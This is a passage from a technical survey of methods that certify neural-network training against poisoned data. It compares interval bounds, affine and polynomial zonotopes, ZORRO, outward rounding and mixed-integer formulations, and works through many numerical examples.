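| 1 | [0.70, 2.90] | [0.90, 2.70] |
| 3 | [0.13, 2.79] | [0.73, 2.19] |
| 4 | [−0.15, 2.78] | [0.66, 1.97] |
| 5 | [−0.43, 2.79] | [0.59, 1.77] |

The upper limit falls until the box contains the optimum at step 4, and then rises. The box widens from the start, but until step 4 its far end is still approaching the optimum.

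The FullCert paper concludes that the algorithm starts diverging as soon as the box contains the optimum. This is stronger than the argument supports, since losing a condition that guarantees convergence doesn't prove divergence. In the MIBP-Cert paper, Lorenz and colleagues say more cautiously that the condition "may fail". With several parameters, it can fail even before the box contains the optimum, because a single coordinate can exclude the optimum while the others still contribute to the product. For the box [1, 3] × [−2, 2], with the optimum at (0, 0) and curvature 1 in both directions, the total is [1, 9] + [−4, 4] = [−3, 13].

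The convergence argument assumes a single optimum, which neural networks don't have, so for them it is only suggestive. The radius identity still holds because it doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, but the true spread may not shrink. Where the loss curves downwards, h is negative and real runs move apart. With αh = −0.1, the true spread grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the same rate as the interval. Runs can also end near different minima, so a wide box may partly reflect a real effect of poisoning.

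FullCert's experiments fit the argument. On the interleaved arcs, training converged consistently for small shifts in the features, but for large shifts it failed from some random starting points. Lorenz and colleagues attribute these failures to "one of the effects" in their analysis, which leaves open whether the poisoning or the loose bounds were responsible.

### Learning rate, number of steps and batch size

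More steps always give the box more chances to widen, but the effect of the learning rate is less obvious. A higher rate widens the box more at each step and also reduces the number of steps needed. For the quadratic loss, the two effects compare as follows:

| αh | Steps to bring an ordinary run within 1% of its starting distance | Growth of the interval radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 96-fold |
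| 0.1 | 44 | 66-fold |
| 0.5 | 7 | 17-fold |

Larger steps give tighter bounds for the same progress, but training diverges when αh exceeds 2. In a network, the direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all the others.

In the FullCert paper, Lorenz and colleagues recommend few steps and a small step size, so that the box approaches the optimum without containing it too early. In the example above, small steps don't achieve this. With αh = 0.1, the box contains the optimum after 4 steps, when its centre has covered 34% of the distance. With αh = 0.01, it does so after 35 steps, when the centre has covered only 30%. Small steps didn't help in their experiments either. Certified accuracy on the arcs was 71% at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, 75% at 1, and 72% at 10. They attribute the increase to faster convergence, which leaves fewer steps for looseness to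 build up.

On the electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made training faster and also made the bounds deteriorate faster. The two findings are compatible because the first comes from comparing finished models and the second from tracking the bounds during training.

In the quadratic example, a batch ten times as large reduces p tenfold if the number of altered samples per batch stays fixed, so the final box is ten times as narrow after the same number of steps. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed instead, training also takes 5 steps rather than 50, and the box becomes about 1,900 times as narrow. But 59% of the initial distance to the optimum then remains, compared with 0.5% after 50 steps.

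This dilution happens only when some samples are clean. FullCert's adversary alters every sample, and certified accuracy on the arcs barely changed with batch size. It was 72.5% for batches of 50 and 100, and 70.5% for batches of 500 and 1,000.

Clipping prevents exponential growth. If every gradient entry lies in [−κ, κ], the radius can increase by at most ακ per step, or by at most 5 over fifty steps with α = 0.1 and κ = 1. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker observed tighter bounds with smaller clipping values when they trained classifiers on the outputs of language models. But in their October 2026 paper, they still say that AGT's bounds may become too loose to be useful with longer training or deeper networks, and that larger batches only partly help.

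### Momentum and Adam

Many training programs use optimizers such as momentum or Adam instead of the plain update. Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT applies to any first-order method, including these, but they derive bounds only for plain gradient descent. In their 2026 paper on exact certification, they note that these optimizers need extra state variables and update equations, which make the optimization problem larger.

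Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, v′ = μv + g, and updates the parameters with θ′ = θ − αv′. The sum v is also uncertain, so a certifier needs an interval for it, and the radii follow

radius of v′ = μ · (radius of v) + radius of g

radius of θ′ = radius of θ + α · (radius of v′)

With momentum μ = 0.9 and a constant gradient radius, the parameter box eventually widens ten times as fast per step as it does under plain gradient descent. Intervals also lose the dependency between v and the parameters, since v contains gradients computed at earlier values of those parameters. On the quadratic loss with αh = 0.01, the interval grows by about 6.5% per step with momentum and 1% without it. The true spread shrinks by about 5% per step in the long run with momentum and 1% without it.

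Adam also keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides by its square root. FullCert's rule for interval division requires a divisor interval that excludes zero, and AGT avoids division altogether. Adam adds a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, to the divisor, which makes the division possible, but the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful. At Adam's first step, the update is α · g/(|g| + 10⁻⁸), so its size can't exceed α. But if g lies in [−0.1, 0.3], the divisor can be as small as 10⁻⁸, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 30 million times α. This is again dependency loss, because g appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

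A separate limit on the whole fraction would prevent this. With Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no update can exceed about 7.3α in magnitude. A certifier could clip the update's interval to that limit, although the box would still widen at every step with an uncertain update.

### Rounding outwards

The identities above assume exact arithmetic. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, which may move a bound inwards. In single precision, a common format for training, one operation can have a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, under the standard model set out in *TAO* (2025). An implementation that does not account for these errors, such as FullCert's, is sound only up to floating-point error.

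The parameter update is especially prone to rounding error because it often adds a very small number to a much larger one. Suppose a parameter is exactly 1 and the change at each step lies in [−2 × 10⁻⁸, 2 × 10⁻⁸]. Both new limits round back to 1, so the computed box remains a single point. Over a thousand such steps, the exact parameter could drift by 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Outward rounding repairs this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, from the forward pass to the update. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in single precision. With outward rounding, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], because single precision can't represent it exactly, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2], which contains the correct value.

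Verifiers for trained networks already round outwards. GPUPoly, which runs on graphics processors, does so with special instructions in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), this rules out the standard matrix libraries, doubles memory use and more than doubles the number of operations. Another verifier, PyRAT, offers outward rounding only on ordinary processors and lets users turn it off for speed (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024).

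Outward rounding encloses the result of exact arithmetic, but the training program rounds too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) separates the certifier's rounding error from the training program's. If a certifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 in that order, it gets [1, 1], while a training program that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0. GPUs may add the terms of a sum in different orders, so the parameters from a real run can fall outside a box that correctly encloses the exact ones.

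By standard error analysis, the rounding error in a sum of m products, added in any order, is at most mu/(1 − mu) times the sum of their absolute values, where u = 2⁻²⁴. For 1,000 products, this factor is about 0.006%. A certifier could widen each limit by one such allowance for its own rounding and another for the training program's, without special rounding instructions, provided it rounds the allowances up.

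Over a short run, these corrections are tiny compared with the effect of poisoning, but the update amplifies them like any other uncertainty. Suppose αh = 0.1 and rounding adds 6 × 10⁻⁸ to a parameter's radius at each step. Even with no poisoned data, the radius grows to just under 0.0001 after 50 steps and exceeds 100 after 200.

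## Affine and polynomial forms that remember shared causes

The parameter box widens at every step because interval subtraction treats a weight and its own gradient as unrelated. An affine form keeps the relation. It writes an uncertain quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of error symbols:

q = c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₖeₖ

Each symbol eᵢ stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. If the forms for two quantities share a symbol, both quantities depend on the same unknown. A single form ranges from c − r to c + r, where r is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients gᵢ.

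Several affine forms together describe a zonotope. In the notation of *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ, where c lists the centres, G holds the coefficients and β lists the symbols. The columns of G are called generators. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. The pair (0.2a, 0.1b), with symbols a and b, describes a rectangle, while (0.2a, 0.2a) describes only a diagonal line segment, although the smallest box around that segment is a square.

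### Sums and fixed linear maps lose nothing

Adding two affine forms means adding their centres and the coefficients of each symbol. Multiplying a zonotope by a fixed matrix A and adding a fixed vector v changes its centre c to Ac + v and its generator matrix G to AG. Both operations are exact, which is enough to fix several of the failures described in earlier sections.

For the quadratic loss with curvature h, suppose the weight is the optimum plus re. The gradient is then hre, and the update leaves a deviation of (1 − αh)re from the optimum. With αh = 0.1, fifty steps shrink the deviation to 0.005 of its original size, as in real runs, whereas the interval grew 117-fold. In the batch of two samples whose gradients contained w₂ with opposite signs, the symbol for w₂ cancels in the average. Ten logits that all move with one symbol have differences of exactly zero, so the closed form for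 the softmax, computed from those differences, gives the correct probability of 0.1.

More generally, when a linear model trains with squared error on clean data, each step is a fixed linear map of the weights plus a constant. A zonotope therefore follows it exactly, for any number of weights and training steps. This includes the model with 100 weights, whose intervals became 59,000 times as wide in ten steps.

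The same holds if the adversary can alter only labels, because the weights never multiply the labels. Take the first section's model, with weight 1, α = 0.1 and the samples (1, 2) and (2, 3), and let both labels shift by up to 0.5. With symbols e₁ and e₂ for the two shifts, the first two steps on this batch give

w₁ = 1.3 + 0.05e₁ + 0.1e₂

w₂ = 1.45 + 0.075e₁ + 0.15e₂

The second weight can therefore be off by at most 0.225, and this bound is exact. Intervals give 0.375 because they treat the weight and its gradient as independent.

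### Products create second-order terms

Multiplying two uncertain quantities is harder. If their forms are c + A and d + B, where A and B are the sums of symbols, then

(c + A)(d + B) = cd + cB + dA + AB

The sum of the first three terms is an affine form. The last term, AB, contains products of symbols, which an affine form cannot include. The usual remedy is to replace AB with a new symbol whose coefficient is the radius of A times the radius of B. The result encloses the product, but the new symbol has no connection to the old ones.

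The expression x(10 − x) shows how much this loosens the bound. For x in [3, 5], write x = 4 + e. The product is 24 + 2e − e², and replacing e² with a fresh symbol gives [21, 27]. The true range is [21, 25], and interval arithmetic gave [15, 35]. For x in [3.9, 4.1], the affine bound is [23.79, 24.21], which is 5% wider than the true range, while the interval bound is still five times as wide as the true range. Halving the uncertainty halves the first-order terms but quarters the second-order ones, so affine forms, unlike intervals, become accurate when the poisoning is weak.

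When the factors share no symbols, though, an affine product can be looser than an interval product. Suppose two unrelated quantities each lie in [0, 2]. Their product is (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂), which the affine rule bounds by 1 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃. This gives the range [−2, 4], while interval multiplication gives [0, 4]. Rump's formula also gives [−2, 4], because the affine rule reduces to it when the factors share no symbols. A certifier can compute an interval alongside each affine form and keep the tighter limits.

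### Keeping the products

A polynomial form keeps the products and powers of symbols instead of replacing them. Two versions are common. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out, an idea that Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, trace to Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino. A polynomial zonotope describes several quantities at once:

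c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · …) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ Hⱼ

The symbols αₗ and βⱼ lie in [−1, 1], and the whole-number exponents E determine which product of symbols multiplies the generator Gᵢ. The first sum represents the dependencies between quantities, and the second is an ordinary zonotope that holds leftover errors. If every product in the first sum is a single symbol to the first power, the whole set is an ordinary zonotope.

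Adding or multiplying polynomials gives another polynomial, so polynomial forms represent both operations exactly. Training a linear model with squared error uses only these operations. A polynomial form can therefore describe every reachable weight exactly after any number of steps, as long as the certifier never has to shorten it.

### One update, calculated four ways

A single update illustrates the differences. The model predicts wx, with squared error and label y = 1. Earlier poisoning has left w in [0.8, 1.2], the adversary can place x anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], and α is 0.1. The symbolic forms are w = 1 + 0.2a and x = 1 + 0.1b.

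| Quantity | Intervals | Affine form | Polynomial form |
|---|---|---|---|
| wx | [0.72, 1.32] | 1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.02c | 1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.02ab |
| 2(wx − 1) | [−0.56, 0.64] | 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.04c | 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.04ab |
| gradient 2(wx − 1)x | [−0.616, 0.704] | 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.04c + 0.064d | 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.08ab + 0.02b² + 0.004ab² |
| α times gradient | [−0.0616, 0.0704] | 0.04a + 0.02b + 0.004c + 0.0064d | 0.04a + 0.02b + 0.008ab + 0.002b² + 0.0004ab² |
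| new w | [0.7296, 1.2616] | 1 + 0.16a − 0.02b − 0.004c − 0.0064d | 1 + 0.16a − 0.02b − 0.008ab − 0.002b² − 0.0004ab² |

The affine column has two new symbols. In the forward pass, c replaces the product ab. The symbol d replaces the second-order part of the multiplication by x, and the coefficient of d is 0.1 · (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.04) = 0.064.

The coefficients of the new affine form add up to 0.16 + 0.02 + 0.004 + 0.0064 = 0.1904, so the weight lies in [0.8096, 1.1904]. The simplest way to bound the polynomial is to bound each term separately. The term −0.002b² lies between −0.002 and 0, and the other non-constant terms can have either sign. The upper limit is 1 + 0.16 + 0.02 + 0.008 + 0.0004 = 1.1884, and the lower limit is 1 − 0.1884 − 0.002 = 0.8096.

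To find the true range, we can write the update as w(1 − 0.2x²) + 0.2x. This rises with w, so the maximum occurs at w = 1.2 and the minimum at w = 0.8. At both values of w, the update falls as x rises across its permitted range. The maximum is therefore at x = 0.9, where the new weight is 1.2 − 0.1944 + 0.18 = 1.1856, and the minimum is at x = 1.1, where it is 0.8 − 0.1936 + 0.22 = 0.8264.

| Domain | New weight | Width | Compared with the truth |
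|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.7296, 1.2616] | 0.5320 | 48% too wide |
| Affine form | [0.8096, 1.1904] | 0.3808 | 6.0% too wide |
| Polynomial, term by term | [0.8096, 1.1884] | 0.3788 | 5.5% too wide |
| Truth | [0.8264, 1.1856] | 0.3592 | |

The weight's original range was 0.4 wide. Only the intervals widen it.

The affine form bounds the updated weight more tightly than intervals do, even though its bound on the gradient is looser. Its gradient coefficients add up to 0.704, so it bounds the gradient by [−0.704, 0.704], while intervals give [−0.616, 0.704] and the true range is [−0.504, 0.704]. The advantage comes entirely from the final subtraction, where 0.04a cancels part of the weight's 0.2a.

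Keeping the polynomial gains almost nothing here if the certifier then bounds it one term at a time. An affine form could give exactly the same bounds by using the fact that b² is never negative and replacing 0.02b² in the gradient with 0.01 plus a symbol of size 0.01. However, the certifier can still compute the true range from the polynomial. The polynomial is linear in a, so its extremes occur at a = 1 and a = −1. Setting a = 1 gives 1.16 − 0.028b − 0.0024b², whose maximum is 1.1856, and setting a = −1 gives 0.84 − 0.012b − 0.0016b², whose minimum is 0.8264. The certifier can't recover this range from the affine form, which no longer links the second-order terms to the symbols a and b.

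### ZORRO: gradient descent on a zonotope of datasets

In ZORRO, Zhu and colleagues apply affine forms to entire training runs of linear models. They designed the method for missing and erroneous data, but the mathematics also covers an adversary who controls the uncertain entries within known limits.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Models & Predictions Arising from Dirty Data* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the encoding with a table of ages, incomes and savings. A missing age between 18 and 120 becomes 69 + 51e₁, and a missing income between 0 and 200,000 becomes 100,000 + 100,000e₂. Savings known only to lie between 8,000 and 9,000 become 8,500 + 500e₃. Each uncertain entry gets its own symbol, and each assignment of values to the symbols gives one possible dataset.

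Two approximations keep the forms manageable during gradient descent. *Linearization* replaces products of symbols with linear terms, as the fresh symbols c and d did above. *Order reduction* then merges some symbols to limit their number. For a single weight, merging can be harmless, since 0.004c + 0.0064d covers the same range as one symbol of size 0.0104, but it loses information if c or d also appears in another quantity. With two weights, the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) form a diamond, and replacing them with the axis-aligned generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) gives a square with twice the area. Order reduction therefore brings back some wrapping, though the certifier can choose which generators to merge and usually picks small ones.

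Zhu and colleagues split the weights into a fixed part, a part that uses the same symbols as the data, and a part that uses the symbols that linearization and order reduction introduced. The interface that Hu and colleagues describe colours the symbols from the data red and those from the approximations green, so users can tell real uncertainty from looseness in the bounds.

### Where the zonotope settles

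Errors from the two approximations build up over many steps and can make the zonotope diverge. ZORRO avoids most of this buildup by solving directly for a fixed point, a zonotope that another step leaves unchanged. According to Hu and colleagues, this amounts to solving a system of linear equations, and a sufficient condition guarantees that the fixed point exists.

The three parts explain why the equations are linear. Let X₀ and y₀ be the centres of the inputs and labels, and let Xᵢ and yᵢ hold the coefficients of symbol eᵢ. To first order, the gradient vanishes when

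X₀ᵀX₀ w_F = X₀ᵀy₀

X₀ᵀX₀ wᵢ = Xᵢᵀ(y₀ − X₀w_F) + X₀ᵀ(yᵢ − Xᵢw_F)

Here w_F is the fixed part, the ordinary least-squares solution on the central dataset, and wᵢ measures how strongly the weights respond to eᵢ. All the symbols use the same matrix X₀ᵀX₀, so a program can factorise it once and reuse the result. Only the remainder requires inequalities, because it must be large enough to cover the second-order errors of one more step, including those it causes itself.

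The one-weight example shows how this works. Suppose training repeats the update with the same sample, so that b stands for the same unknown at every step. The coefficient of a shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16 and eventually to zero, so training forgets the initial uncertainty. The coefficient of b goes from −0.02 to −0.1, which agrees with the equations above. Now write the weight as 1 − 0.1b + ρn, where n is a symbol for the remainder and ρ is its size. One update changes ρ as follows:

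- In the prediction error wx − 1, the first-order terms in b cancel, leaving ρn plus second-order terms of at most 0.1(0.1 + ρ) = 0.01 + 0.1ρ.
- Multiplying by x adds at most 0.1(ρ + 0.01 + 0.1ρ) = 0.001 + 0.11ρ.
- The update subtracts 0.2 times this result, so the new remainder is 0.8ρ + 0.2(0.011 + 0.21ρ) = 0.842ρ + 0.0022.

The remainder stops changing at ρ = 0.0022/0.158, or about 0.0139, and at this fixed point the zonotope bounds the weight by [0.886, 1.114]. Interval bounds do not converge. The best weight for a given x is 1/x, which ranges over [0.909, 1.111], so the zonotope is about 13% too wide.

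A fixed point doesn't always exist. If x may vary by δ instead of 0.1, each step multiplies the remainder by 0.8 + 0.2(2δ + δ²), which is below 1 only if δ is less than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With δ = 0.5, real training still converges for every permitted x, but the remainder grows by 5% per step without limit. Other ways of linearizing would change the threshold, as would adding a penalty λw² to the loss, a common way to keep weights small. The penalty relaxes the condition to 2δ + δ² < 1 + λ, so λ = 0.3 is enough for δ = 0.5, but it changes the model being trained.

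The fixed point and AGT's final box bound different things. If a step maps a set of weights into itself for every permitted dataset, a run that starts inside the set can't leave it. When the loss has a single optimum and training converges to it, the set must contain that optimum. Zhu and colleagues therefore claim to enclose all possible optimal models. Their enclosure doesn't depend on the initial weights, whereas an AGT certificate applies to one random seed. But it doesn't bound the weights of a run that stops early. Starting at w = 0.5 with x = 1, one update of the example model gives 0.6, far outside [0.886, 1.114].

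### What ZORRO reports for real records

In the savings example of Hu and colleagues, models trained on two plausible repairs of the table predict savings of 8,100 and 7,300 for a 20-year-old with an income of 90,000. ZORRO's range of [7,000, 8,200] contains both. Their figure also gives two predictions for a 70-year-old, but the second, 11,500, doesn't match the model printed beside it, which yields about 7,500. That value would fall outside the stated range of [8,500, 12,000]. This looks like a mistake in the illustration rather than in the method.

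Their larger demonstration uses data on 1,338 people in the United States to predict health-insurance charges from family and health information. Charges range from about $1,000 to $60,000, and a prediction counts as robust if it can vary by at most $250. The prediction for one 18-year-old with a body mass index (BMI) of 37.29 can vary by $590, so it fails. For a 25-year-old with a BMI of 32.23, the range is $225, which passes. The model's overall score is the share of test records that pass, and users can vary the tolerance to see how the score changes.

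Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between these two people to the BMI weight, which is more uncertain than the weight for age. That can't be the full explanation, because the first person's BMI is only 16% higher but the range is 2.6 times as wide. Shared symbols could account for the rest. If the BMI weight and the model's constant term depend on the same unknown with opposite signs, their effects cancel for a person with a typical BMI and add up for someone far from it. Separate intervals for the two parameters would lose this cancellation and make both predictions look unreliable.

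### Symbols multiply and polynomials grow

Affine forms take much more memory than intervals. A zonotope that extends in every direction of parameter space needs at least as many generators as there are parameters. For 10,000 parameters, a dense matrix of generators has at least 100 million entries, compared with 20,000 bounds for a box. Passing a zonotope through a layer also takes roughly as much computation as one ordinary forward pass per symbol. Xie and Alanwar store the leftover errors as a box, which saves memory because each of its generators affects only one coordinate.

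Polynomial forms grow faster still. In the one-weight model, the update w(1 − 0.2x²) + 0.2x raises the weight's degree in x by two at each step, so a weight that starts as an exact nonzero number becomes a polynomial of degree 2T after T steps. The number of possible terms also grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. With ten uncertain entries, a linear model trained on full batches could need up to 184,756 terms per weight after five steps and about 30 million after ten. Hu and colleagues cite this growth as the reason for linearizing.

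In a network, the degree grows exponentially because the weights of different layers multiply one another. For example, a model with two weights in a row and no activation function predicts vwx, and the gradient for v is 2(vwx − y)wx. If both weights have degree D in x, the updated weights have degree 3D + 2. Starting from exact weights, the degrees are 2, 8, 26 and 80 after the first four steps, and 3ᵀ − 1 after T steps.

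The exact range of a short polynomial can also be hard to compute. Consider a sum of terms −eᵢeⱼ, one for each link in a network. The sum is linear in each symbol when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum at some point where every symbol is 1 or −1. Finding that maximum means dividing the network's nodes into two groups with as many links between the groups as possible, which is the NP-hard max-cut problem. So even for polynomials of degree two, no known method finds the exact range efficiently in general, and certifiers instead use bounds such as the term-by-term one.

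Zonotopes avoid this difficulty when computing the range of one quantity, but not in every task. *Estimating Inconsistency Response Surfaces under Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical System Development* (2026) cites a proof by Froese and colleagues that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. A certifier would face this problem if it had to check that a training step maps a candidate zonotope into itself, so practical checks must use simpler conditions that are sufficient but not necessary.

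### Why networks gain less

In a network, affine forms must also enclose functions that are neither sums nor products, such as ReLU. When a ReLU's pre-activation lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the standard affine enclosure is the band between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), which resemble CROWN's. The band's height is −lu/(u − l), or only 0.0005 for a pre-activation in [−0.001, 0.001].

The affine enclosure gives the same output range as CROWN on the small network from the earlier sections. With x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = 1 + e₂, the first hidden unit is exactly 2 + e₁ + e₂, and the second becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃. The output is −1.5 − 0.5e₁ − 1.5e₂ + 0.5e₃, which lies in [−4, 1].

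But the forms are also useful in the backward pass. The loss gradient is −5 − e₁ − 3e₂ + e₃, and multiplying it by the second hidden unit gives the gradient for the output weight 1. Multiplying the two forms and collecting the second-order terms before bounding them gives [−12, 8.5]. The interval product gave [−20, 0], so keeping the tighter limit on each side leaves [−12, 0]. The true range is [−6.25, 0]. Affine forms remove over half of the error that better forward bounds couldn't, because they record that both factors depend on x₂.

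The derivative of the ReLU is a different matter. It jumps from 0 to 1 when the pre-activation z crosses zero. Suppose a tilted band of half-height h around the line sz + t contains the derivative on both sides of zero. Just below zero, the derivative is 0, so the bottom of the band can't be above it:

t − h ≤ 0

Just above zero, the derivative is 1, so the top of the band can't be below it:

t + h ≥ 1

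Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives 2h ≥ 1, so every tilted band is at least 1 high, whatever its slope and however narrow the range of z. The constant band [0, 1] has exactly this height. A slope might still help by cancelling something later, but it can't reduce the uncertainty at this point. Polynomials can't reduce it either, because the same argument works for any continuous curve in place of the line.

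With the constant band, the affine product can give a looser bound than interval multiplication. In the small network, the gradient that reaches the second hidden unit's pre-activation is the loss gradient, in [−10, 0], times a derivative in [0, 1]. Interval multiplication gives the correct range, [−10, 0], but the affine rule gives [−10, 5], which no longer rules out a positive gradient.

The derivatives of smooth activation functions have no jumps, so polynomials can approximate them. The approximation still needs an error term, because no polynomial zonotope can represent the curve of a sigmoid exactly, as Xie and Alanwar show. They also show that the choice of polynomial matters. Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the point z = m on which they are centred. For a standard sigmoid, they stop converging once the range extends further than √(m² + π²) from m in either direction, which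 is about 3.14 for a logit around zero, and a higher degree doesn't extend this limit. Chebyshev polynomials spread their error over the whole range and have no such limit, but they need a higher degree as the range widens.

When Xie and Alanwar enclosed the function 1/(1 + 25x²) over [−1, 1], a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and a Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree was 1.3 times as wide. They also derive what they believe is the first polynomial enclosure of the softmax. This enclosure might help with poisoned training of classifiers, where the loss gradient contains the softmax, but they tested it only on trained models and control systems.

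Evidence from a related problem suggests that low-degree polynomials may be of limited use when many parameters are uncertain. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) tried to certify a simulated neural network running on wave-based hardware, whose physical settings could each vary within a range. In the worst direction the search found for one model, the first-order Taylor term was 2.5% of the size of the correct output. The second-order term was almost as large, at 2.2%, so discarding it or bounding it loosely would ruin the result. The third-order term was still 1.8%, and only the fourth fell below 1%. The study found Taylor models usable only for small ranges, for a similar reason. In one model, almost half of the second-order effect came from interactions between layers, and a network's training step also multiplies uncertain weights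 across layers.

### A budget of n samples has the wrong shape

ZORRO suits data in which the doubtful entries are known, but it is less suited to an adversary who may alter any n samples. Suppose the symbols e₁, e₂ and e₃ stand for changes to the labels of three samples, and the adversary can alter only one label. At most one symbol can then differ from zero, so the permitted points form three crossing line segments, which aren't a zonotope. Their convex hull is an octahedron, which isn't a zonotope either, because its faces are triangles and every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

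A plain affine form has to let all the symbols vary, so it overstates the direct effect of the tampering as much as a plain average of the poisoned intervals does.

Combining the methods would avoid this. A certifier could average the clean gradients as affine forms, which keeps them linked to the weights, and then bound how much altering each sample could change its gradient. For each coordinate, it would add a fresh symbol whose size is the sum of the n largest possible changes, divided by b. The resulting form contains the true descent direction, which equals the clean average plus the changes to at most n samples. The gradient's contraction towards the optimum could then narrow the zonotope, while the fresh symbols account for the altered samples. However, these symbols have no link to the altered data, so the form would lose the cancellation that ZORRO exploits when the same sample is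 used again. For arbitrary substitutions, the certifier would also have to bound clipping, which needs its own band wherever a gradient might or might not reach the limit κ.

### Which forms anyone has used for poisoned training

For neural networks trained on poisoned data, published methods use intervals or optimization. The longer AGT paper by Sosnin and colleagues explores parameter sets defined by intervals, polytopes (sets defined by linear inequalities) and mixed-integer constraints. Every zonotope is a polytope, but the paper doesn't use the zonotope's symbolic form, which makes linear maps quick to compute. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues still described the earlier certificates as interval or optimization-based relaxations at each step.

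Zonotopes have been used to track poisoned or uncertain data through training only for linear models, in ZORRO. Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models appear not to have been used for poisoned training. Either could in principle enclose a network's training step, but the benefit is uncertain because of the memory they need and the jump in the ReLU derivative.

Several papers with similar titles use zonotopes during training, but not to describe what a tampered dataset could have done to the weights. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) passes zonotopes of inputs through a network and computes sets of gradients to find a single set of weights that resists altered inputs. The 2024 work on reinforcement learning trains agents for the same purpose. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the approach to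 train functions that prove a physical system stays out of dangerous states.

The closest use of polynomial zonotopes handles uncertain weights but not training. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) bounds the outputs of trained networks built from analog circuits, whose properties vary in manufacturing. It covers fully connected and convolutional networks for handwritten digits, so polynomial zonotopes may also be able to bound the forward pass of a poisoned training step for networks of that kind.

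Hybrid zonotopes could fix the problem with the budget. They add symbols that can only be −1 or 1, as well as linear constraints on the symbols. A certifier could use one of these two-valued symbols per sample to mark it as altered or clean, and a constraint to limit the number of altered samples to n. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses them to train networks for safety, not to handle poisoned data. Finding the range of a quantity in a hybrid zonotope requires mixed-integer optimization because it involves searching over the two-valued symbols.

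## Exact bounds on one step by mixed-integer optimization

Intervals, affine forms and polynomial forms carry a set of values through the training step one operation at a time, while mixed-integer optimization handles the whole step at once. It treats every input, weight, activation and gradient as an unknown and writes each operation as a constraint on these unknowns. A solver then finds the smallest and largest value each new parameter can take.

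MIBP-Cert is named after the resulting type of problem, a mixed-integer bilinear program. "Bilinear" means constraints can contain products of two unknowns. "Mixed-integer" means some unknowns must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1.

### One step as a list of constraints

For a ReLU network with the hinge loss, Lorenz and colleagues use these constraints:

| Part of the step | Constraint |
|---|---|
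| Permitted data | x − ε ≤ x̃ ≤ x + ε |
| Current parameters | θ_L ≤ θ ≤ θ_U |
| Layers | ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ |
| ReLU | z = max(0, ẑ) |
| Loss gradient | −y if yŷ ≤ 1, otherwise 0 |
| Backpropagation | d⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = σ′(ẑ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ⊙ (W⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ d⁽ᵏ⁾ and ∂L/∂W⁽ᵏ⁾ = d⁽ᵏ⁾ (z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)ᵀ |
| Update | θ′ = θ − α · (average gradient) |

The parameter limits and the update appear once per step, and the other constraints appear once per sample. Weights multiply activations in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass, and activations multiply gradients. These products make the constraints bilinear because the weights, activations and gradients are all unknowns.

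The ReLU needs a binary variable a, equal to 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. If the pre-activation ẑ is sure to lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the ReLU is equivalent to

z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a), 0 ≤ z ≤ ua

If a = 1, the first two inequalities force z = ẑ. If a = 0, the last one forces z = 0, and the first then requires ẑ ≤ 0. The longer AGT paper by Sosnin and colleagues prints the second inequality as z ≤ ẑ − Ms, where s stands for a and M is a large constant. Combined with the first inequality, this version would rule out every active unit.

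The variable a is also the derivative of the ReLU, so the backward pass can reuse it. This removes an error in the interval method, which allows a unit to have a large activation and a derivative of 0 at the same time. The hinge loss works the same way, with a second binary variable that indicates whether the sample is inside the margin.

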